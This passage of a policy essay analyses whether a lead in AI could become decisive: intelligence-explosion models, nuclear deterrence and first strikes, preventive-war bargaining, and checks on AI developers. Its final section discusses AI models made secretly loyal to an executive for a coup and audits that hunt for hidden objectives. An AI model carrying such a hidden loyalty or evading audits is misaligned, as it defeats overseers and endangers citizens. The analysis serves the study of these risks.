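So the leader can pull much further ahead in capability even if the follower's lag in time never grows. But these figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to measure capability so that "64 times" has a definite meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen at a roughly steady rate, but the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given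 opponent. A system that is 64 times as capable on one scale may be only modestly better on another, and neither scale shows who would win a war.

Ord thinks that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. He discusses a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader is twice as fast as the rival at the end of the leader's third year. Nine months later the leader is four times as fast, and about two months after that, sixteen times.

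In this model, speeds become infinite after four years, which will not happen. Ord expects rounds of improvement to stop getting shorter at some point, because even very clever engineers need time to train a model or make a chip. If each round doubled capability and took at least a month, a six-month lead would never make the leader more than 64 times as capable as the rival. Progress would later slow as AI approached some upper limit, and the rival might reach the same limit six months after the leader. In that case, the leader would have an enormous advantage for only a short time, and would have to use it before the rival caught up.

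William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the amount of research AI could do is growing at least 25-fold a year. Better and more efficient models account for a factor of about ten, and additional chips account for the rest. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If both trends continue after AI does as much research as people, a side with a six-month lead would have AI that could do five times as much research as the AI of a rival with similar resources.

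They also estimate a roughly even chance that AI would keep accelerating its own progress through better software, without more chips. Most inventions that help to improve themselves do not lead to this kind of acceleration. They give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time in designing the next one but did not make photocopiers improve faster and faster.

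### From a lead to domination

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney suggests three ways a state that alone had superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage: outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons, or undermining its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thinks such a state would be more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably defeat a nuclear deterrent.

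Faster economic growth would probably be too slow a way for a country to turn a lead of months in AI into a permanent one, because rivals would have time to copy the technology. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, its share would take ten years to reach about 77 per cent.

New weapons might make a lead decisive faster. Aschenbrenner expects the leader's military advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and *The three main doctrines* lists cyberattacks that could completely disable a rival's means of retaliation. AI might also make it much easier to find an enemy's warheads, missiles and submarines, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite others who worry about an impenetrable missile defence.

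A leader would have to be very sure that such methods worked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike against a nuclear power is worthwhile. Let *π* be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. Victory must then be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

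Suppose the strike costs 10 and retaliation would cost 1,000:

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Victory must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 11 |

A government that valued victory at 100 would strike if 99 per cent sure of success, but not if 90 per cent sure. *Strategic Preemption* contrasts this with the race for AGI, in which it makes the disputed assumption that the winner will dominate the loser completely and need not fear retaliation.

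### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon argues against the idea that a lead in AI can become decisive in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He notes that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If the United States cannot use its present superiority to control North Korea, becoming even richer and better armed would not obviously help.

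To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed its rival's ability to retaliate or an almost perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. If the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, that would rise to about 82 per cent, still leaving nearly a one in five chance that at least one weapon survived.

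The attacker also could not test the plan, which would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working as intended on the first attempt. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. It could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about an enemy who was trying to make those assumptions false. The enemy could deploy decoys, or choose its movements by tossing coins in private so that no outsider, however intelligent, could predict them.

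An attacker that hacked the enemy's command system might not need to destroy its weapons. To prevent this, Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from outside networks more rigorously and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. A successful hack would probably disable the system only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

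Missile defence faces similar problems. The enemy could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or attack without missiles. Fearon thinks a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities, much as drug smugglers get large quantities past border guards. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could keep their missile submarines in lakes. Fearon says a colleague suggested Lake Superior for the United States and Lake Baikal for Russia.

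This argument is powerful because the attacker has to stop almost every weapon, while the defender needs only a reasonable chance that a few will get through. Many of the countermeasures do not require advanced AI, so a state far behind in AI could still use them.

A state that is behind in AI may not have time to respond to the leader's new weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a leader might find a weakness in its rival's submarines long before the rival could replace them. Some of Fearon's countermeasures, such as hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities, would be much quicker, but a world in which states did this would be extremely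 dangerous even if nobody could dominate it.

Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at judging whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas would be at working out how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something beyond our understanding, but they reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon reasonably answers that if AI might do literally anything, policy becomes impossible, and the only sensible course would be to destroy all such research everywhere. He also admits that his countermeasures would fail against AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt any particular plan for disarming a nuclear power, but weaker reason to be sure that none would work.

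Fearon also does not rule out a decisive lead. He accepts that the first army to use AI well might take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, which is most countries, or marginal territory from a nuclear power. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. A rival would probably bid high to avoid conquest, but not to protect a distant ally or a share of world trade. The country ahead in AI might therefore get its way on almost everything short of conquest.

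### Slow adoption and fast copying

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how quickly anyone could put a lead to use. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built with them, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their buildings and their workers' jobs around them, which took nearly forty years. On this view, a country with a six-month lead in AI methods would lose it long before its army and industry had changed much.

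So far, adoption looks slow. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Fearon argues that armies would also adopt AI slowly, because even if AGI designed a brilliant swarm of drones, someone would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use the drones.

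However, an army that expects a war may reorganise around AI much faster than a company that is already making money. AI that could do whole jobs might also require less reorganisation than tools that people have to learn to use. And some weapons need no factories, so a developer could use a hacking model on the day its training finished. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a leader could quickly outgrow the rest of the world economically or build a new kind of army, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could carry out a devastating cyberattack.

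Rivals may also catch up by stealing or copying. A rival that steals a model three months after its developer finished it is then three months behind, however far behind it was before. But if capability doubles every month, a three-month lag is still an eightfold gap, so espionage is most effective when progress is fairly slow. The rival would also have to keep stealing, and would need enough chips to run the stolen models.

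In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A separate analysis in October 2025 put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Such gaps are too small to be decisive at recent rates of progress, but they would matter more if progress sped up. A seven-month lead amounts to about 3.4 times the capability if capability doubles every four months, and 128 times if it doubles every month. The estimates also cover only models that people outside the companies can test. A company that used its best model for research without releasing it could be further ahead than outsiders knew.

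### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. It can be put in three steps:

1. In the past, research effort had to double each time AI methods became twice as efficient, just to keep progress at the same speed. Methods are twice as efficient if they reach the same capability with half the computing power.
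2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. If each point made AI researchers about 15 per cent more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double research effort. AI would then supply the extra effort that it needed for the next doubling, and any larger gain would make progress accelerate.

The current figure seems to be lower. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when the gains from AI were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and each round of improvement would speed up the next by less. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true rate lower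 still, but they also think the rate has been rising.

The result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on how fast AI methods become more efficient, which outsiders can't measure well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also report an estimate of tenfold. On that estimate, with their other figures unchanged, each doubling of efficiency would require only about 40 per cent more research effort. AI that made researchers 9 per cent more productive per point would be enough to supply it.

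The laboratories' own measures support the same conclusion but do not settle it. Anthropic says that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research, its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much computing power it devotes to AI coding rather than how much that coding contributes to its research.

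Other obstacles could stop an acceleration soon after it began. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work besides final training runs, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is most likely in fields where a computer can easily check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. AI might therefore become extremely good at hacking but remain little help in finding submarines.

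Better data would narrow the disagreement considerably. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their methods are improving and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. Ord would require the leading companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially in training. He warns that no finite set of results can prove whether growth will explode, but a fall in the doubling time from four months to one would give governments enough warning without such proof.

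None of this would show whether a lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. To test this, a navy could use the best available AI to hunt for its own submarines under realistic conditions, year after year. Repeated failure to find them would support Fearon, although a navy that found them easily would have a strong reason to keep the result secret.

### A lead over one's own citizens

A ruler needs a much smaller lead to dominate his own citizens than to dominate another state. Citizens have no nuclear-armed submarines to deter him, so Fearon's argument does not apply to them. In Two Palaces, neither ruler has any lead over the other, but each controls all the advanced AI in his country.

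Suppose a government keeps the best AI to itself and lets everyone else use models that are a year old. If capability doubles every four months, the government is eight times ahead. That lead might achieve nothing against a nuclear power, but it could be decisive against an opposition party, because the government also controls the police and can cut off its opponents' access to data centres. A government doesn't need to be near the frontier to suppress opposition, either. The facial recognition that helped Chinese police prevent unrest before 2020 was primitive by today's standards.

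A temporary lead in AI may also be decisive within a country. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change might give political elites a brief surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. A state that briefly falls behind a foreign rival can recover if it keeps its independence, but citizens whose ruler uses a brief lead to take over the courts and the electoral commission may have no peaceful way to recover, even if they later get AI as good as his.

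Slow adoption would give citizens some protection, since replacing an army with AI takes years and people would notice. But it would not help much if the police adopted AI faster than the courts and newspapers that watch them.

An AI company may have far better models than its government, but the government controls the police and the military. A lead of a few months gives the company little power if the police can still arrest its chief executive. The lead would matter much more if the police relied on the company's models to decide whom to arrest.

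## Whether an expected shift in power leads to war

Governments may have to respond to a rival's lead in AI long before anyone knows whether that lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A government that expects the lead to become decisive may think attacking before then is safer than waiting. Whether it attacks depends partly on what it could get by negotiating instead.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

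War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. Delaney imagines that Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. Suppose they are quarrelling over territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Strongland can expect to gain 70 by fighting, and Weakville 10. Any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both than war, so they should be able to agree on one, however unequal their power.

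In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead each other about it. According to Delaney, the Soviet Union purportedly flew the same fighter planes over its military parades more than once so that foreigners would overestimate how many it had. If Weakville wrongly thought the odds were even, it would give up at most 60, while Strongland would insist on at least 70. They would then fight, although a deal could have left both better off.

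AI creates a lot of private information. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. Delaney points out that a government with spies in its rival's leading project would still know roughly how far ahead or behind it was, so successful espionage might make war less likely. Espionage could also make war more likely by revealing something alarming.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Ukraine might accept the loss of some territory in return for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees it could not trust Russia not to attack again and take more. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty. Delaney argues that they could not punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. China might be glad to live alongside an American superintelligence if the United States shared the benefits and left China alone, but it would have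 to rely on American goodwill forever.

### A model of a closing window

*Demonstrating Restraint* cites a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell as a standard account of how a shift in power can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. This example is in the style of his models, and its numbers are only illustrative:

In *The Closing Window*, two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 a year. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, so the whole flow is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole flow, and the war lowers each side's payoff by *c* a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year one of them will be certain to win.

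If the declining state fights now, its expected payoff is (0.5 − *c*)/0.1. If it waits, its rival can give it at most this year's whole flow, worth 1, because the rival can take everything next year. It therefore fights if *c* is less than 0.4.

If *c* is 0.1, war is worth 4 to each state and wastes 2 of the 10. Both would prefer to war a deal that gave the declining state the whole flow this year and slightly more than a third of it in every later year. The rising state would sign this deal now, but by next year it would have no reason to keep it.

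Whether war breaks out depends heavily on how fast power shifts. Suppose *c* stays at 0.1, but the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero over ten years, by five percentage points a year. In the first year, war is still worth 4 to the declining state. Waiting is worth up to 4.15, made up of at most 1 from this year's flow and 3.15 from the option of fighting next year, so the rival can prevent war by conceding enough of this year's flow. If the decline takes only five years, the option of fighting next year is worth 2.7. Waiting is then worth at most 3.7, and the rival can't prevent war even by conceding the whole of this year's flow.

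Nuclear weapons reverse the result by making war much more harmful. If a nuclear war would do 10 a year more harm than a conventional one, a state certain that its attack would lead to nuclear war would do far better to wait and lose the flow. If nuclear war were only a possibility, the state would accept up to a 3 per cent chance of it.

The declining state may fear losing more than the flow, though. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Suppose that defeat, now or later, would also cost the state its independence, which it values at 5 a year. War now is then worth (0.5 − 2.5 − *c*)/0.1, and waiting is worth 1 − 45. The state will now accept much more danger:

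| What the state expects to lose by waiting | It fights if *c* is below | Highest risk of nuclear war it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The flow | 0.4 | 3% |
| The flow and its independence | 2.4 | 23% |

Nuclear weapons are therefore very effective at preventing wars over ordinary stakes, but less effective at restraining a state that expects to lose its independence anyway. The risk of war thus depends partly on whether rivals expect the winner of an AI race to conquer them or only to become richer and more influential.

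### Preventive war and the atomic bomb

The American monopoly on atomic weapons, from 1945 to 1949, is probably the closest precedent. Some people wanted the United States to take advantage of it before it ended, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The United States did not attack, and in 1950 President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

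A war would have been very destructive, and the United States might not have won it quickly. It had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. A military review in 1949 concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb until 1953. Many Americans also thought it would be wrong to start such a war. Even without moral objections, the model would predict restraint, because *c* was high, the shift looked slow, and the United States expected to lose its nuclear monopoly but not its independence.

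President Kennedy worried deeply about China's nuclear programme. In 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack might miss some facilities. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later but did not go on to dominate Asia, as some American officials had feared it would.

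Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq was fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate. Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders, and nine days later the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran fired missiles back, but it had no nuclear weapons. Afterwards, inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. During a further conflict with the United States in March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

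These cases suggest that states attack a rival's programme when they think they can survive the response. The risk of an open attack between the United States and China therefore seems fairly low, since each could answer an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. Sabotage is more of a concern, because a government might expect to damage a rival's AI project without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting one.

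Desperate leaders sometimes attack even when the response is likely to be ruinous. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which attacked the much stronger United States in 1941. Japan had lost access to American oil, and its leaders expected the country to grow weaker each month. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss in the AI race might reason similarly. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But leaders would find it much harder to judge a rival's progress from a training run than to identify a missile in a photograph.

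### Is parity or dominance safer?

Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in *World Politics* (1958), holds that peace is most likely when one state that is satisfied with the international order is far more powerful than the others, and that war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. Balance-of-power theorists think that rough equality makes states cautious, while a dominant state will be tempted to abuse its strength. Amodei's plan for democracies to stay far ahead fits Organski's theory, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on a balance of power.

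Some historical cases support each theory. Germany caught up with Britain before 1914, and the two went to war. But the United States overtook Britain at about the same time without a war, and the Soviet Union later reached rough nuclear parity with the United States peacefully.

According to bargaining theory, states can keep the peace at any ratio of power, because a weak state can settle for a small share, but they risk war when power shifts faster than any bargain can be adjusted. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), which Rendall and colleagues cite on preventive war, argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects to decline. Germany in 1914, for example, feared Russia's growth. If Copeland is right, the risk of major war comes mainly from a state that expects to fall behind, even if it is currently ahead.

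This supports Katzke and Futerman's warning that a long lead could provoke an attack. A world led by democracies might be peaceful once everyone had accepted it, but other states would be tempted to attack while the democracies were gaining dominance. A balance of power would avoid this danger only while it lasted.

### What leaders would have to believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most direct study of this question. It identifies variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

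In the model, one possible reason for this is that a state with a monopoly on AGI starts with better odds of winning a war, so it has more to lose. If its chance of winning is 90 per cent now but will fall to 50 per cent once its rival has AGI too, it fights whenever *c* is below 0.8, twice the limit for the declining state in The Closing Window. It would also know what AGI could do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to go to war over something that nobody had built yet.

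However, the United States let its atomic monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, which had no bomb to retaliate with. A state with a monopoly on AGI would probably face a rival that already had nuclear weapons and could retaliate. The state with the monopoly may be more likely to attack than its rival, but what happened in the 1940s supports Burdette and Demelash's view that an attack is unlikely.

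Mueller argues that AI would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and they decided that attacking was a good idea. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, as Fearon thinks, a government could still attack because it wrongly feared that its rival would soon be capable of one.

The same is true of beliefs that prevent war. Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies make the breakthrough, expecting to steal or copy it and put it to better use. Mueller thinks they might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. One of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product. If its military uses spread as gradually as those of computers did, as this reader also expects, no single day would seem like the last chance to attack.

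RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to launch a preventive attack especially strong, but could also make leaders reluctant to take a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND study concludes that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI may become can prepare for it, but may also become more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant seems worse, since they might then discover the danger in the middle of a crisis. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell what AGI will do for its army. Bold predictions such as Aschenbrenner's could help a Chinese general argue for an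 attack, but they also help AI companies attract investment, and these companies are heard more on this subject than the American government.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps wants a faster race to put an end to dangerous uncertainty like that of 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises, including over Berlin and Cuba. She also hopes that AGI could help governments foresee how a blockade or sanctions might lead to war. Rivals could keep separate systems and test them with common methods.

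Kreps's argument assumes that governments and companies can observe signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training. She acknowledges that a state that is open while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. A race gives states a stronger reason to hide, so moving as fast as she recommends may undermine the openness her argument depends on.

Brundage observes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a long time to develop the ideas and contacts that steadied their rivalry, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But people gave the orders in those wars, so the evidence may not apply to forces that can escalate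 without human orders.

Kreps and Brundage worry partly about different causes of war. More openness would reduce private information, as Kreps hopes, but a faster race would worsen the commitment problem. In The Closing Window, neither state has secrets, and they still go to war when the decline takes five years, but not when it takes ten. So it seems better for states to make the race more open without making it faster.

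### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

A leading state could try to remove its rivals' motive for attacking by convincing them that it would not destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States might do this with China. Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. If they gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, they would put the chance of being destroyed at 12.5 per cent. Persuading them that the United States was only 20 per cent likely to use the advantage this way would reduce this to 5 per cent, which might be enough to keep them from attacking. Reassurance would probably fail if they were certain that the advantage was coming and that the United States wanted to use it.

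Reassurance is hard for two reasons, which the paper calls the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The power shift problem is that a promise binds a state only if breaking it would leave the state worse off than keeping it, and a state with a decisive advantage might gain so much by breaking its word that damage to its reputation would hardly matter. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it had the advantage. The type shift problem is that a sincere government may be replaced by an aggressive one, or may become aggressive once it has the power to dominate. For example, a Chinese official who completely trusted the current US president could still fear the next one.

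Public promises are therefore probably too weak by themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to do it. Delaney suggests a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would be a strong guarantee if rivals could verify it, but the system could also be retrained to comply. The paper describes its more effective mechanisms as speculative.

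The United States would also have to reassure China about American companies. Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. The Pentagon has since awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies, including Google, which makes this view harder to dispel.

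Restraint may still be worth trying, because it does not have to be perfect or permanent. If China expected to catch up within a few years, it would only need to believe that the United States would restrain itself until then.

### Taiwan

A war over AI might begin in Taiwan because of its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China already claims the island, so its leaders could go to war over it without believing in superintelligence, and AI might only need to give them a reason to act sooner.

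American chip controls, which are meant to preserve the US lead in AI, may have made invading Taiwan slightly more attractive to China. Because the controls keep China from buying Taiwan's best chips, China would lose less if a war destroyed the factories, and American AI companies would suffer most. An invasion would still not be sensible, since it could lead to a wider war and would disrupt China's economy in many other ways.

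Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan fought for reasons other than AI, either side might still attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Companies' data centres could become targets even if neither government thought AI justified a war.

### Wars outside the great powers

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so the prospect of nuclear war does not restrain them as it does the United States and China. Under the model, preventive wars over AI therefore seem more likely among weaker states. Fearon observes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country that expected its neighbour to gain a similar advantage from AI might attack first.

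Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers have neglected wars that aren't between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. In 2024 there were 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. The paper examines whether such conflicts could lead to a war between great powers, help terrorists or make people more likely to lose control of AI.

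One way to estimate the yearly risk of a wider war is to multiply the number of smaller wars that start each year by the chance that great powers become involved, the chance that their involvement escalates, and the chance that nobody stops the escalation. With made-up figures of five new wars a year and chances of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the risk is 0.5 per cent a year. If AI left leaders less time to think, and the chance that nobody stops the escalation rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the yearly risk would double even if there were no more smaller wars than before.

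During the Cold War, no proxy war grew into a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded, rather than to low risk. Leaders had hours to decide, and a patron could deny responsibility for what its allies did. Faster, more automated fighting could weaken both protections. This argument seems plausible, but dozens of proxy wars without a superpower war are also some evidence that the risk from each one is small.

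People also learn to use new weapons in wars. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about drones. So far, fighters have passed on skills rather than advanced AI. With capable open-weight models, they might pass on both, which is another risk of dividing control of AI very widely.

Kempkey and colleagues reject the assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power war, at least as causes of escalation and terrorism. But they do not estimate the risk of great-power war, and they mostly judge whether a risk rises rather than by how much. The paper gives good reason to study smaller wars, but it cannot show how much attention they deserve compared with the rivalry between the United States and China.

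### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be about what leaders expect. Delaney asks whether China would expect to become nearly powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. He adds that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not matter if China's AI stayed nearly as good. Intelligence agencies could try to find out how large a gap Chinese leaders would tolerate, and American leaders should ask themselves the same question. Crisis games can show how officials reason about such a gap, but not whether they would take the same risks if real cities were at stake.

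Historians could also collect every case in which a government expected a rival to gain a much more powerful weapon, including the many in which it did nothing. The famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember attacks and serious plans to attack. With a fuller list, researchers could test whether governments attacked more often when the shift was fast, when retaliation was bearable or when they feared for their survival. If even fast shifts rarely led to attacks, there would be less reason to fear a preventive war over AI.

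Some evidence will appear only as AI improves. If a government began to treat a rival's training runs as a military threat, it would probably move its own data centres, order new plans for attacking the rival's data centres, and warn the rival in private. Those warnings would be the best sign that the risk had become serious, and they might also be the last good opportunity to negotiate.

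## Whether those who control AI can be held to rules

Chinese leaders who doubted an American promise of restraint would want to know who in Washington could stop a president from breaking it, and American citizens have the same reason to ask.

People sometimes say that even after engineers make AI obedient, we still have to "solve governance". Inside a state or a company, solving governance would mean that even the leader could not use AI to take or keep power illegitimately. A rule achieves this only if somebody else can find out that the leader is breaking it, can stop the leader, and can keep their job after trying. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who look for misconduct in federal agencies. Eight months later, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

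### Checks on developers

A government could buy AI for its army and ministries from several companies, so that no one could capture the whole state by making a single company's AI secretly loyal to them. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, an executive whose company's robots were secretly loyal to him would control a third of the army instead of all of it. But Davidson thinks a tenth of the robots might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, so the other two thirds would have to be ready to resist. The companies' systems might also share a flaw, for example if they were trained on the same data. And having several suppliers does not restrain a president who commands all the robots.

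Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties in an AI system before anyone relied on it. In principle, they would examine its training data, check who had altered it, and test whether it breaks rules when doing so would benefit a particular person. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the team that could only query the model from outside did not. Auditors therefore probably need more than the ability to query a model, and companies guard that further access most closely.

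More audits help only if the auditors use different methods. If each audit has a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty, five independent audits together have an 83 per cent chance. If all five use the same tests, they may do little better than one. Somebody also has to confirm that the system the army runs is the one the auditors examined.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, who could see models that a company uses but does not release. This access matters because a secretly loyal model might help build its successors. But the evaluators would be there with the company's permission. They would be a much stronger check if the company could not remove them and they could report their findings to a regulator or legislature without its approval.

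The White House accord of September 2026 also gives outsiders a role. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
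- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

This structure is sensible for preventing accidents, but the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. An auditor might also check whether a model hacks other people's computers but never check whether it is loyal to the chief executive. The accord's demands apply to the companies, not to the president who signed it.

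State laws are harder to abandon. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It also protects employees who report dangers. But it does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it mainly addresses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control rather than coups. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

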